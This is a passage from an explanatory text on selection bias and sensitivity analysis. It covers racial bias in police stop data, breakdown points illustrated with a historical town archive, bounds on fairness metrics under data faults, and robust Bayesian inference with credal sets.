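A researcher may also want the average effect of race over all recorded stops, including those of white civilians. This requires knowing how often officers would have used force if the people in the 100 white stops had belonged to a minority. Those stops were all serious encounters, so the researcher needs the rate of force in serious minority stops, but the files contain only the combined rate for serious and trivial ones.

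Even if she knows that ρ is 0.5, she doesn't know how many of the 40 uses of force against minority civilians occurred in the 100 serious stops. By Assumption 3, the rate of force in those stops was at least the overall 20%, and it could have been as high as 40% if all the force occurred in them. If the white civilians had been minority civilians, police would therefore have used force against them between 20 and 40 times instead of 30, a change of −10 to +10. Adding the ten discriminatory uses already found among minority stops gives a total effect of 0 to 20 uses over 300 stops, or 0 to 6.7 percentage points.

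In the example, the true value is 3.3 points, since officers treat assault the same way regardless of the person's race. Without Assumption 3, the lower bound would fall to −6.7 points. These bounds are sharp and follow from the same reasoning as Fréchet's bounds.

If the researcher also had a count of the encounters that did not lead to a stop, she could calculate the effect over all encounters exactly, though she could still only bound the average effect over recorded stops. For example, if officers had seen 1,000 people of each group, they would have stopped 20% of minority civilians and 10% of white ones, which implies that ρ is 0.5. The effect over all encounters would then be 4% − 3% = 1 percentage point. Knox and colleagues propose collecting such counts from traffic cameras, which photograph every passing car. In a shorter account of the work, they also suggest studying situations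 in which police meet people without regard to race, such as random checks for drunk drivers.

### Estimating ρ from other evidence

Stop files alone are compatible with any value of ρ from 0 up to, but not including, 1, much as the town archive is compatible with any value of q. Knox and colleagues therefore treated ρ as a sensitivity parameter. They calculated the effect for each possible value and then looked for outside evidence about which values were plausible.

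Andrew Gelman, Jeffrey Fagan and Alex Kiss compared New York police stops in 1998–99 with the previous year's arrests of each racial group. Knox and colleagues used this work to estimate that differences in arrests could not explain 32% of stops of Black civilians or 35% of stops of Hispanic civilians. They consider these figures conservative because past discrimination probably inflated the arrest numbers.

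The other came from hit rates, the share of stops in which officers found evidence of the suspected crime. Sharad Goel, Justin Rao and Ravi Shroff had estimated hit rates for 2008–12 of 3.8% for white suspects and 2.5% for Black suspects. If always-stops of Black civilians had the same hit rate as white stops, then

2.5 = (1 − ρ) × 3.8 + ρ × h,

where h is the hit rate in anti-minority stops. Solving this gives ρ = (3.8 − 2.5)/(3.8 − h). The result is smallest when h is zero, so ρ must be at least 1.3/3.8, or 0.34. If the anti-minority stops did turn up some evidence, say in 1% of cases, ρ would be 0.46.

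This bound depends on Assumption 2 and on equal hit rates in always-stops. Critics of such tests object that these hit rates may differ even without discrimination. If the white people whom officers would stop regardless of race were more likely to carry something illegal, white hit rates would be higher even with ρ at zero. Knox and colleagues acknowledge the objection and make equal hit rates an explicit assumption.

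They also find it encouraging that two such different methods gave similar results. This agreement is useful but limited, since 0.32 falls just below the minimum of 0.34, though the two figures come from different years. Both also depend on the New York police's own stop files, so errors in how officers filled them in could affect both.

### What the correction changed in New York

Knox and colleagues applied the method to about 5 million pedestrian stops that New York police recorded between 2003 and 2013. The economist Roland Fryer had used the same data in a 2019 study of police use of force. Knox and colleagues kept his control variables, which included age, gender, precinct, time of day and the civilian's behaviour.

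Police used force on Black and Hispanic civilians 779,894 times in these records. The uncorrected estimate is that about 10% of those uses, or 75,000, would not have happened if the civilians had been white. The corrected estimate is 39%, or about 307,000. For handcuffing, the correction raises the estimated number from about 10,000 to 56,000.

Nearly three-quarters of the 39% therefore comes from the correction, which is proportional to ρ. If ρ is zero, the figure is 10%, and each increase of 0.1 in ρ adds roughly 9 percentage points. Someone who doubts that a third of minority stops were discriminatory can still use the calculation with a smaller ρ.

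Knox, Lowe and Mummolo report in *Corrigendum* (2026) that their table of bounds for different kinds of force contained an error, because their code used a ρ of 0.35 for Black civilians instead of the stated 0.32. The table gave a lower bound of 16.6 extra handcuffings per 1,000 stops for Black civilians compared with white civilians. This bound increases linearly with ρ, and at 0.32 it is 15.5, as the article's text already stated. The plain estimate was 3.9. *Erratum* (2020) had earlier corrected the lower bound on extra cases of Hispanic civilians being pushed against a wall from 26 to 22 per 1,000 stops, compared with a plain estimate of 2.4.

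The *Corrigendum* mentions only the table, which does not contain the 39% figure. Even if the same mistake had affected that figure, correcting the mistake would lower it by less than 3 points.

Knox and colleagues also found that Fryer's analyses of more serious force had dropped every stop with a lesser kind of force. In the analysis of batons and pepper spray, this removed 99.8% of all uses of force. A researcher can thus add further selection to a record that officials have already selected. The 10% and 39% figures count any use of force, so this problem doesn't affect them.

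### The dispute over subset ignorability

Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, are more optimistic about ordinary comparisons. In their main example, a police officer arrests someone and writes a report, and a prosecutor reads it and decides whether to bring charges. The officer may have discriminated, but the researcher wants to know whether the prosecutor did. Gaebler and colleagues imagine an experiment in which someone changes "white" to "Black" in the report before the prosecutor sees it. The arrest and the rest of the report are already fixed by then, so controlling for them doesn't remove any of the prosecutor's discrimination.

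Without such an experiment, the researcher compares similar reports about people of different races. This works under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose reports are otherwise alike, the race that the prosecutor perceives must be unrelated to how he would decide if he perceived one race or the other. The condition could fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher never saw, and those statements were more common in white people's cases. Gaebler and colleagues applied the method to about 20,000 felony arrests in a large American county. They suggest that it might also work when one officer makes both decisions, such as when he stops a driver after glimpsing her skin tone and later reads a name on her licence that suggests another race.

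Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) replied in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that for police stops the condition holds only if separate biases cancel out exactly. If there are no anti-white stops, the condition would require officers to be as violent towards jaywalkers as towards people committing assault. They compare relying on such coincidences to arguing that a picture of a chair may show two chairs, one hiding the other, an example they take from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. They do credit Gaebler and colleagues with openly stating an assumption that other researchers had left implicit.

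Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. In the jaywalking example, changing a person's apparent race after the stop would make no difference, because force depends only on the offence. Gaebler and colleagues want to measure this effect, which is therefore zero. Knox and colleagues want to measure the effect on minority stops, which is 5 points. The plain comparison gives −10, which matches neither effect. If the files recorded the offence, comparing assaults with assaults would correctly give zero, but there would be no white jaywalkers to compare with the minority ones. Gaebler and colleagues advise restricting attention to cases with suitable matches, which would leave out the stops in which the ten discriminatory uses of force occurred.

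The rest of the disagreement is about how much the researcher can see. If a prosecutor sees only the report, and the researcher has it too, subset ignorability is reasonable and doesn't require a lucky cancellation. When two reports differ only in the person's race, the prosecutor has no other reason to treat the two people differently. An officer on the street sees and feels much that is never recorded, so Knox and colleagues have the better argument about police use of force.

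Anyone specifying a fair procedure must choose how much earlier injustice to undo. Gaebler and colleagues take the arrest as given and remove only the effect of race on the prosecutor's decision. Knox and colleagues go back further and also remove its effect on the decision to stop someone, but not on earlier decisions about where to send officers.

### Using differences between officers

In *Selection Bias and Racial Disparities in Police Use of Force*, Goncalves, Mello and Weisburst (2025) estimated selection from police data without borrowing a value of ρ. They studied arrests in Chicago and Seattle, where they could see which officers worked each shift. Some officers make many more arrests than others on comparable shifts, so a strict officer's records may include people whom a lenient officer would have let go.

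They assume that officers with the same assignment encounter the same potential arrests, and that the strictest of them would arrest anyone the others would. The racial mix of the strictest officers' arrests then matches that of everyone at risk of arrest. Together, the assumptions limit how far the racial mix of other officers' arrests can differ from that of the strictest officers, and the data passed a test of those limits.

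Black civilians made up 56% of the people arrested but only about 49% of those at risk. Officers used force in 2.3% of arrests of non-Black civilians, and the rate was 0.55 percentage points higher for Black civilians. The correction raised this gap to 1.1 points.

This correction has the same form as Knox and colleagues' formula. In place of ρ is the proportion by which non-Black people at risk were less likely to be arrested than Black people at risk. The two racial mixes imply that

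1 − (0.49/0.51) × (0.44/0.56) = 0.25.

The corrected gap is then 0.55 + 0.25 × 2.3, or about 1.1 points. The 0.25 is somewhat below the New York figures, but it is for arrests in other cities, not stops, and it compares Black civilians with everyone else.

The corrected gap is a difference in risk, and discrimination may not explain all of it. Goncalves and colleagues find that about 70% of the gap remains when they compare people of the same gender and age arrested for the same type of offence. They also applied their estimate of selection to Fryer's figures on police shootings, in which Black civilians had appeared, if anything, less likely to be shot. The correction reduced that difference but did not reverse it.

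The method corrects too little for discrimination when all officers share a bias. If even the strictest officer arrests Black people for conduct that he tolerates in white people, the method counts those Black people as being at risk, but not white people who behave the same way. The racial mix of his arrests then already includes discrimination, which the method leaves uncorrected.

### From officials' conduct to norms

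These studies estimate how officials treated people under existing rules. A researcher needs a further argument to learn which rules a fair procedure would have set. In the jaywalking example, the police could reduce ρ to zero and end the discrimination in stops either by stopping white jaywalkers as well or by no longer stopping any jaywalkers. The files contain no evidence about which policy the town's residents would have chosen.

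Parts of the method carry over to historical records of official conduct. Suppose a manor's steward decided which claims to a dead man's house the court heard, and the court's book lists only the claims he let through. Widows and sons each won half of their recorded claims, so the court looks even-handed. But surviving charters support 60% of the widows' recorded claims and only 40% of the sons'. By the reasoning used for hit rates, the steward would have refused at least a third of the sons' claims, (60 − 40)/60, if widows had brought them.

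A claim that never reached the court could not win there, just as officers use no force on a person they don't stop, so the formula applies. The sons' advantage is at least 0 + 1/3 × 50, or about 17 percentage points. If widows had brought the claims that the sons brought, they would have won at most a third of them.

The assumptions are harder to defend here than in New York. One is that the steward never let through a widow's claim that he would have refused from a son. Another is that widows and sons brought comparable claims, which is doubtful if custom gave them different kinds of right. The bound on the steward's selection also requires that strong claims from both groups had charters equally often. If sons with strong claims were more likely to hold charters, the share of sons' claims that he let through unfairly would have been even larger.

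The formula cannot be used the same way for opinions. It depends on knowing that the outcome is zero for everyone officials kept out of the record, but people missing from an archive still had views. Counting every unrecorded adult in the widow example as a zero would give only the lower end of the worst-case set, 12%.

Goncalves and colleagues' idea could be more useful for opinions. If several clerks took turns recording testimony at the same court, the records of the clerk who included the widest range of people might show what the others left out. A historian would have to argue that the clerks faced similar crowds and that the most thorough clerk recorded everyone any other clerk would have. Even then, the records would omit people whom every clerk ignored.

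Evidence about how officials behaved can also change how much weight a historian gives to court judgments. If she finds that the steward favoured sons, she has less reason to treat the court's decisions as the settled custom of the manor. She would need other sources, such as petitions, to learn what the widows he turned away thought the custom should be.

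## How much hidden bias would overturn a conclusion

If the unrecorded views are missing at random, support for the widow's rule is exactly 30%, while the worst-case bounds run from 12% to 72%. Few historians would believe either extreme. Servants and women probably disagreed somewhat with propertied men about widows' houses, but support reaches 12% or 72% only if every unrecorded adult took the same side. Sensitivity analysis covers the cases in between. The analyst limits the strength of the hidden bias, calculates the identified set, then repeats the calculation with looser limits. Knox and colleagues did this for police stops, calculating the effect of race for each value of ρ.

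For the town, a convenient measure of hidden bias is an odds ratio. The odds of endorsement are the number of endorsers for each opponent, which among the propertied men is 0.30/0.70, or 0.43. Let Λ (capital lambda) be the largest factor by which the odds among the unrecorded could differ from this, in either direction:

(0.30/0.70) / Λ ≤ q/(1 − q) ≤ Λ × (0.30/0.70).

If Λ is 1, the two groups had the same odds and q is 30%, as it is when data are missing at random. If Λ is 2, the odds among the unrecorded were between 0.21 and 0.86. Odds of x correspond to a share of x/(1 + x), so q lies between 17.6% and 46.2%. Total support is then between 23% (0.12 + 0.6 × 0.176) and 40% (0.12 + 0.6 × 0.462). As Λ grows, the set approaches the worst-case bounds.

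| Λ | Every adult counts equally | The two groups have equal weight | Only the unrecorded decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 23–40% | 24–38% | 18–46% |
| 4 | 18–50% | 20–47% | 10–63% |
| 10 | 14–61% | 17–56% | 4–81% |
| No limit | 12–72% | 15–65% | 0–100% |

When every adult counts equally and Λ is 4, the upper end is 49.9%, just short of a majority. A majority requires q to exceed 63.3%, where the odds are 0.633/0.367, or 1.73, which is 4.03 times the propertied men's odds. The conclusion that the rule lacked a majority therefore has a breakdown point of about 4.03, the smallest hidden bias at which it no longer follows. The breakdown point is 5.44 if the two groups have equal weight and 2.33 if only the unrecorded count. The weaker conclusion that fewer than 60% of all adults supported the rule holds until Λ reaches 9.3.

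### Who got into the archive

The same number also describes how people entered the archive. Suppose the town had 1,000 adults and exactly half endorsed the rule. The archive accounts for 400 people, so we can find the figures for the other 600 by subtraction.

| | In the archive | Not in the archive |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsers | 120 | 380 |
| Opponents | 280 | 220 |

An opponent's odds of appearing in the archive were 280/220, or 1.27, which is 4.03 times an endorser's odds of 120/380, or 0.32. Comparing the table's rows gives the same odds ratio as comparing its columns, (280 × 380)/(120 × 220). *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) uses Bayes' rule to make the same switch between rows and columns in studies of treatments, turning a limit on how far outcomes differ between groups into a limit on the odds of selection.

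Odds are easy to misread as probabilities. In this table, 56% of opponents and 24% of endorsers appear in the archive, so opponents were 2.3 times as likely to appear, although the odds ratio is 4.03.

Λ can be large even if the clerk did not favour opponents, so proving that he was indifferent to opinions does not show that Λ is close to 1. He may have written down every propertied man's opinion and nobody else's, whatever anyone thought about widows. If women mostly endorsed the rule, leaving them out would have made endorsers much less likely to appear.

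### From smoking to missing opinions

Sensitivity analysis became well known through the dispute over smoking. Critics of the early studies had suggested that some hidden factor, perhaps a gene, caused people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied by stating how strong such a factor would have to be. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, so if smoking had no effect, the factor would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Nobody had found such a factor, though Cornfield and colleagues could not rule one out altogether.

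Paul Rosenbaum turned this kind of reasoning into a general method in the 1980s. His parameter, Γ, limits how far two people who look alike in the data can differ in their odds of receiving a treatment. *Model-assisted sensitivity analysis for treatment effects under unmeasured confounding* (Tan, 2022) compares Rosenbaum's model with the marginal sensitivity model, which Tan introduced in 2006. Tan's parameter, also written Λ, limits how far a person's odds of treatment can differ from the average odds among people who look alike. Matthew Masten and Alexandre Poirier later proposed c, which limits the difference between two probabilities instead of the ratio between two odds.

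We can apply these methods to the town by replacing "receiving the treatment" with "appearing in the archive". This is a fairly small extrapolation. In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing* (2021), Dorn and Guo note that researchers have used a similar approach in survey sampling, where missing answers are the usual problem.

The running example's Λ is like Rosenbaum's parameter, because it compares opponents directly with endorsers. Tan's scale compares each group with the average odds of appearing, which are 400/600, or 0.67. At the breakdown point, endorsers' odds are this average divided by 2.11 and opponents' odds are the average multiplied by 1.91, so Tan's parameter has to reach 2.11, the larger of the two factors. Masten and Poirier's scale uses differences in probability. The average probability of appearing is 40%, and the endorsers'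 24% and the opponents' 56% are each 16 percentage points away from it.

| Parameter | What it limits | No hidden bias | Majority becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbaum's Γ (Λ in the town) | Ratio between the two groups' odds of appearing | 1 | 4.03 |
| Tan's Λ | Ratio between either group's odds and the average odds | 1 | 2.11 |
| Masten and Poirier's c | Gap between either group's probability and the average probability | 0 | 0.16 |

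All three breakdown points describe the same 1,000 adults. Masten, Poirier and Ren (2025), in *A General Approach to Relaxing Unconfoundedness*, show that Tan's model and c are special cases of one general kind of assumption, and they warn that related checks don't necessarily provide independent evidence that a result is robust. A historian whose conclusion survives all three has run one check, expressed in three different units. Readers who compare published values also need to know the scale, because a limit of 2 gives support of 23% to 40% on the scale used for the town but 21% to 48% on Tan's.

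### Small faults in fairness audits

Researchers who audit algorithms have applied sensitivity analysis to many datasets at once. An auditor typically checks an algorithm against a fairness metric, such as whether it makes errors equally often for two groups. Fawkes and colleagues calculated how misleading such a check could be when the data have modest faults. They assumed the auditor sees only each person's group, actual outcome and predicted outcome.

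One study looked for three faults in 14 standard datasets. The recorded outcome may be a stand-in for the one that matters, as when a file lists new convictions instead of new crimes. Some people may be missing from the data. An organisation's policies may also have influenced the outcome, as when a bank charges some borrowers more interest and so makes them more likely to default. Every dataset had at least one of these faults, and about 60% had all three.

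For each dataset, Fawkes and colleagues trained 18 models, using three types of model and six fairness metrics. They then increased the assumed size of each fault and calculated the worst value the metric could truly have. Demographic parity, which only requires favourable predictions to be equally common in each group, was the most robust. Predictive parity, which compares how often predictions are right, was the least robust.

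Missing data can change an error rate more than the share of favourable predictions, partly because the error rate may be calculated from fewer people. Suppose an auditor has data on 950 members of a group and is missing another 50. Including the missing people would change the group's share of favourable predictions by at most about 5 percentage points. But an error rate may be based on only 100 of the 950. If the algorithm made ten errors among those 100, the measured rate is 10%. If all 50 missing people belonged to the same category as those 100 and the algorithm was wrong about every one, the true rate would be 60/150, or 40%.

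Faults can also combine. Fawkes and colleagues trained a model on Adult, a widely used dataset, to satisfy equalised odds, which requires false positive and false negative rates to be the same across groups. With up to 5% of outcomes wrong and up to 5% of the population missing (the town archive lacks 60%), the upper bound on the true inequality reached the metric's maximum. The audit therefore could not rule out extreme unfairness without further assumptions, though it did not show that the model was unfair.

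In the town too, false entries and missing people can together make a majority possible at levels where neither would alone. Support is at most 40% if up to 10% of the entries are false and q equals the true endorsement among propertied men, or if every entry is correct and Λ is 2. With both, the propertied men's true endorsement could be 40% and q could be 57%, which gives total support of 50.3%. The breakdown point for Λ falls from 4.03 with no false entries to 2.79 if 5% could be false and 1.96 if 10% could be. If 20% could be false, support could reach 50% even if endorsement were the same among the unrecorded as among the propertied men. Masten and Poirier call the line through such combinations a breakdown frontier.

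An assumption can make the bounds much narrower, but this helps only if the assumption is true. Fawkes and colleagues give an example based on COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. The data leave out people who reoffended without getting caught. If getting caught depended only on a reoffender's group, an assumption called missing at random within groups, those who were caught would represent all reoffenders in that group. The measured share of reoffenders whom a model wrongly rated low risk would then be exactly right, however many others had escaped, but only because the assumption removes the uncertainty. Like Molinari, Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with few assumptions.

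### Hidden causes and causal fairness

Other studies examine how much of a difference between groups comes from discrimination when important causes are missing from the data. *Causal Fairness Under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) places bounds on three effects. In predictions of prison sentences, race could have a direct effect, an indirect effect through the defendant's criminal history, and a "spurious" association through common causes such as birthplace. Family background and housing could influence several of these variables without being recorded. The bounds come from a generalised form of Tan's model, in which a parameter Γ limits the strength of such hidden causes.

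In tests on artificial data, where the true effects were known, the bounds contained the truth as long as Γ was large enough. The paper also compares three prediction models. The first ignores fairness, the second limits unfairness assuming there is no hidden bias, and the third limits the worst unfairness that the bounds allow. The table gives averages over five runs for one level of hidden bias. An accuracy of 1 means the model always ranks cases correctly, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

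| Model | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores fairness | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 | 0.82 |
| Fair if nothing is hidden | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 | 0.79 |
| Limits the worst case | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 | 0.76 |

The first model's intervals are 0.08 and 0.11 wide and exclude zero, so the conclusion that it is unfair holds under this much hidden bias. The second model still has a direct effect of about 0.05, although its results varied by about as much from run to run. The third model's effects are close to zero, with a modest loss of accuracy. Under stronger hidden bias, the loss was sometimes much larger. In one setting, accuracy fell from 0.80 for the first model to 0.52 for the third, which makes the third model's fairness of little value, because a model that guesses at random also treats every group alike.

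Schröder and colleagues also predicted the sentences of drug offenders in a survey of American prisoners. The model that ignored fairness predicted much longer sentences for non-white offenders, while the third model, with Γ set to 2, predicted similar sentences for both groups. Nobody knows the true effect of race in these data, so we can't tell whether 2 was large enough. When the strength of hidden causes is unknown, Schröder and colleagues suggest raising Γ until the interval for an effect includes zero. That value is the breakdown point for the conclusion that the data are unfair.

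Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, bounded the same three effects for COMPAS. They counted a score above 5 out of 10 as high and compared African-American defendants with all others, defendants over 30 with younger ones, and men with women. They used a search algorithm and background knowledge to build a diagram of which variables could cause which, allowing for hidden common causes. They then sampled 4,000 models that fitted the diagram and the data, and reported the middle 95% of the results. These Bayesian intervals can be narrower than worst-case bounds.

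The diagram contains no path by which race affects the score, either directly or through the defendant's record. Those two effects are therefore zero by assumption, and the spurious effect has to account for the whole observed gap of 25.4 percentage points in the chance of a high score. The estimated range for the spurious effect is narrow, from 23.5 to 27.7 points, but it depends on that assumption. If biased policing had given Black defendants longer records, part of the gap would be an indirect effect, which the diagram excludes. COMPAS meets Kusner and colleagues' definition of counterfactual fairness on race despite the gap. Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because an algorithm could infer something like a defendant's postcode and use it against African-Americans.

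The study draws no conclusion about sex. It again assumes that the direct effect is zero. The indirect effect is between −2 and +17 points, and the spurious effect is between −13 and +15 points.

Whether being over 30 raises or lowers the chance of a high score depends on how the effect is defined. Rho and colleagues conclude that it directly lowers the chance, although their interval, −23.5 to +0.1 points, just includes zero. When they ask what would have happened to defendants over 30 if they had been younger, they find that being younger would have directly raised the chance by 3 to 45 points, which supports their conclusion. But under Kusner and colleagues' measure, being over 30 raises the chance for defendants with more than two prior charges, by 3 to 37 points for those charged with misdemeanours.

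The COMPAS study has no parameter like Λ. Its diagram plays a similar role by setting some effects to exactly zero, and readers can't relax that assumption gradually. Rho and colleagues designed their method to combine several diagrams, which would help, but they used only one for each attribute.

### Defending a value of Λ

Reporting results for different values of Λ is most useful when readers have some idea which values are realistic. *A simple sensitivity analysis method for unmeasured confounders via linear programming* (2023) lists the difficulty of defining a plausible range as one weakness of the marginal sensitivity approach.

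One common answer is to compare the hidden bias with something observable, which is called benchmarking. Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett developed a formal version of this for regression in 2020. Schröder and colleagues, who cite their work, explain that an expert may be able to say that hidden causes are no stronger than a known cause, or than some multiple of it.

Suppose the richer half of the town's propertied men endorsed the widow's rule 20% of the time and the poorer half 40%. The odds of endorsement were 0.25 and 0.67, a ratio of 2.67. If the unrecorded people differed from the propertied men by no more than the two halves differed from each other, Λ is 2.67 and support was between 20% and 44%, so the rule lacked a majority. If the odds ratio could have been 1.5 times as large, Λ is 4.0, almost exactly the breakdown point.

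Critics of benchmarking object that hidden factors need not resemble observed ones. Paul Diegert, Masten and Poirier added in 2022 that several popular benchmarking methods assume that hidden factors are uncorrelated with observed ones. Both objections are hard to answer for the town. Sex is the most obvious influence on opinions about widows, but the archive includes only men. Sex was also closely tied to wealth, since few women owned property. A benchmark taken from a biased record can measure only differences among the people it includes, which may be the smallest differences in the town.

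Outside evidence is therefore more useful, even when it is incomplete. Suppose a neighbouring parish did question everyone, and 25% of its propertied men and 50% of its other adults endorsed the rule. The odds ratio there was 3. If it was no larger in the town, support in the town was between 20% and 46%. The historian only has to assume that the gap between the groups was no larger in the town, not that the rule was equally popular in both places. That assumption could still fail if, for example, the parish's women already had secure rights and cared less about the rule.

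A petition can set a lower bound on support. If 90 unrecorded women in a town of 1,000 adults freely signed a petition for the rule, then q was at least 15% and total support at least 21%. The petition doesn't lower the upper bound, because people who didn't sign may also have endorsed the rule. To rule out a majority, the historian needs evidence of opposition from at least 220 of the 600 unrecorded adults.

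Diaries cover too few people to limit q, but they can explain why people held their views. If a servant writes that she hopes her mistress will keep the house because the heir would dismiss the staff, the historian has reason to expect other servants to hold similar opinions. The historian then has to judge how many servants were in the same position.

### Who sets Λ

A sceptic could fairly object that, for a single rule in the town, this method only moves the decision from choosing a limit on q to choosing a limit on Λ. The two limits are the same limit in different units, and the archive contains no information about either. A historian who wants to deny that there was a majority can set the limit on Λ at 3, and one who wants to leave the question open can set it at 5.

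The usual reply is to report the breakdown point and let readers judge. A reader who doubts that servants and women had more than twice the propertied men's odds of endorsing the rule can conclude that it lacked a majority, but the question stays open for a reader who thinks five times the odds quite possible, given that the rule decided whether women kept their homes.

The reply is stronger when an archive covers several rules. If 45% of the propertied men had endorsed a rule, the conclusion that it lacked a majority would break down at a Λ of 1.4. If only 10% had endorsed it, the breakdown point would be about 30. Readers can see that the first conclusion is fragile and the second fairly safe without agreeing on a value of Λ. A historian who applies the same Λ to every rule also has less room to choose convenient limits than one who sets a separate limit on q for each rule.

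To report a breakdown point, the historian still has to choose a fair procedure and a conclusion to test. The breakdown point for the widow's rule ranges from 2.33 to 5.44 across the three procedures in the example. A breakdown point of 4.03 also doesn't measure how likely it is that the true ratio was larger.

The breakdown point is also subject to sampling error. If the historian copied out only 200 of the propertied men's opinions, their 30% would be uncertain by 6 points either way, and the breakdown point could be anywhere from 2.6 to 6.5, a range wide enough to change many readers' minds.

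## Representing the remaining uncertainty with sets of probabilities

A breakdown point shows how much hidden bias would overturn a conclusion, but not how likely that much bias is. Someone who has to act on whether most of the town would have endorsed the widow's rule will want a probability, and can get one by putting a distribution over q, the share of endorsers among the unrecorded adults.

A historian with no opinion about q might choose a uniform prior, which makes every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The mean of q is then 0.5, so expected support among all adults is 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 42%. Majority support requires q to exceed 0.633, which has a probability of 37%.

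These numbers depend on what she treats as equally likely. Suppose she remembers that opponents of the rule could have favoured either the eldest son or the parish, and treats every division of the unrecorded adults among the three answers as equally likely. The mean of q then falls to one third, expected support to 32% and the chance of a majority to 13%. Or suppose the town had 1,000 adults and she treats each of the 600 unrecorded ones as a separate coin toss. Expected support is 42% again, but q is now almost certain to be within a few points of 50%, and a majority is practically impossible. Each of these priors expresses ignorance in some sense, and nothing in the archive would help her choose between them.

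If a historian knows nothing about any of the possible answers, splitting one into two shouldn't change the probability of the others. Piatti, Zaffalon and colleagues (2009), in *Limits of Learning about a Categorical Latent Variable under Prior Near-Ignorance*, call this the embedding principle and note that the uniform distribution violates it. They also accept the symmetry principle, that an ignorant person has no reason to favour one answer over another. The statistician Peter Walley proved that no single distribution satisfies both principles. The only model that satisfies both allows every uncertain event any probability from 0 to 1.

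### Priors that no data can revise

Under partial identification, a poor prior can do harm even in a large study, where the data would usually outweigh it. Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, attribute this to the need for what they call an unrevisable prior. Let p be the share of propertied men who endorsed the rule. More entries from the archive improve the historian's knowledge of p, but they never change what she believes about q for a given p, because every value of q fits every possible archive equally well. For example, if her prior on q is uniform and independent of p, it will be the same after a million entries.

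She could link p and q, for example by assuming that q is within 20 percentage points of p and that all values in that range are equally likely. On learning that p is 30%, she would conclude that q is between 10% and 50% and that the rule lacked a majority. She would have changed her view of q because of the archive, but only through the assumed link, which she cannot test with any of the archive's entries.

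Moon and Schorfheide (2012), in *Bayesian and Frequentist Inference in Partially Identified Models*, compared the intervals that Bayesian and frequentist statisticians use to report uncertainty in such cases. A Bayesian 90% interval contains the truth with 90% probability, given the prior and the data. A frequentist 90% interval comes from a procedure that would capture the truth in at least 90% of repeated samples. The two normally agree in large samples, but they show that under partial identification the Bayesian interval leaves out parts of the estimated identified set, while the frequentist interval extends beyond it.

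With a uniform prior and an enormous archive, a Bayesian 90% interval for the town's support could run from 15% to 69%. It excludes 13%, although 13% fits the archive exactly as well as 40% does. A frequentist interval based on only 200 opinions would run from about 10% to 74%, because the ends of the identified set are uncertain.

A Bayesian can still learn something from the data. *Bayesian analysis in moment inequality models* examines models whose assumptions are inequalities between averages. As data accumulate, the probability of values outside the identified set shrinks towards zero very quickly, but inside the set it stays positive. A Bayesian historian would therefore soon assign almost no probability to 80% support, whatever her prior, but her relative confidence in 20% and 60% would always come from her prior.

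### Using every prior on the missing part

Giacomini and Kitagawa propose keeping a single prior for the part that data can revise and allowing every possible prior for the rest. In the town, the historian would choose one prior for p and combine it with every distribution of q. She would then report the lowest and highest probabilities that these combinations assign to a claim.

She can find the lowest and highest probabilities of a claim without trying every prior. The lowest is the probability that the claim is true throughout the identified set, and the highest is the probability that it is true somewhere in the set. Take the claim that support was at least 10%. The lower end of the set is 0.4p, so the claim is true throughout the set if p is at least 25%. If 60 of 200 copied opinions endorse the rule and she starts with a uniform prior on p, the lowest probability of the claim is about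 95%, whatever anyone thinks about servants and women. For the claim that a majority endorsed the rule, the lowest probability is 0 and the highest is 1.

In the 2020 working-paper version, Giacomini and Kitagawa also suggest measuring how much of a result comes from the unrevisable prior. They divide the width of the ordinary Bayesian interval by the width of an interval that is valid for every prior, and subtract this ratio from 1. In a very large archive, the second interval is the identified set, which is 60 points wide. The uniform prior on q gives a 90% interval 54 points wide, so the measure is 10%. A historian who is sure that q is between 20% and 40%, with all values in that range equally likely, gets an interval about 11 points wide and a measure of 82%. The measure can mislead when the question is about a threshold, because it is only 10% for the uniform prior even though the 37%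 chance of a majority comes entirely from that prior.

They applied the many-prior method to a standard model of how monetary policy affects the economy. When they assumed only the signs of certain effects, ordinary Bayesian results came largely from the unrevisable prior. All the 90% intervals they reported under the many-prior method included zero. Christiane Baumeister and James Hamilton had already warned that supposedly uninformative priors in such models can make results look more informative than they are.

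Some economists still defend a single prior, and Giacomini and Kitagawa take no position on whether a researcher should use one prior or many. A single prior seems reasonable when it expresses knowledge the historian can defend, such as what women in several neighbouring parishes said when their courts asked them, but it is hard to justify if she chose it only because she had to choose one.

### Credal sets

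A credal set is a set of probability distributions that together represent someone's beliefs. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that a person may reflect carefully on her evidence and conclude that any exact probability would be arbitrary. Walley considered lack of information the most important reason for using a set.

Suppose the historian thinks the mean of q could be anything from 0.3 to 0.7. Her credal set contains every distribution with a mean in that range. Her lower expectation of support is 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 30%, and her upper expectation is 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 54%.

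De Cooman and Zaffalon (2004), in *Updating beliefs with incomplete observations*, explain these two numbers as prices. If a ticket pays £1 for each percentage point of support, the historian is willing to buy it for anything below £30 and sell it for anything above £54. Between those prices she is not disposed to do either. Standard Bayesian theory requires her to name one price at which she would do both. De Cooman and Zaffalon reply that if she has little information, such a price would be arbitrary and would not reflect any real preference.

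The range from 30% to 54% is for expected support. Actual support could still be 12% or 72%. The current limits on the mean of q do not limit the chance of a majority, because the credal set includes one distribution that puts all its probability on q = 0.7, which would make support 54%, and another that puts it all on q = 0.3, which would make support 30%. If the mean of q were at most 0.5, the chance of a majority could be no higher than 0.5/0.633, or 79%.

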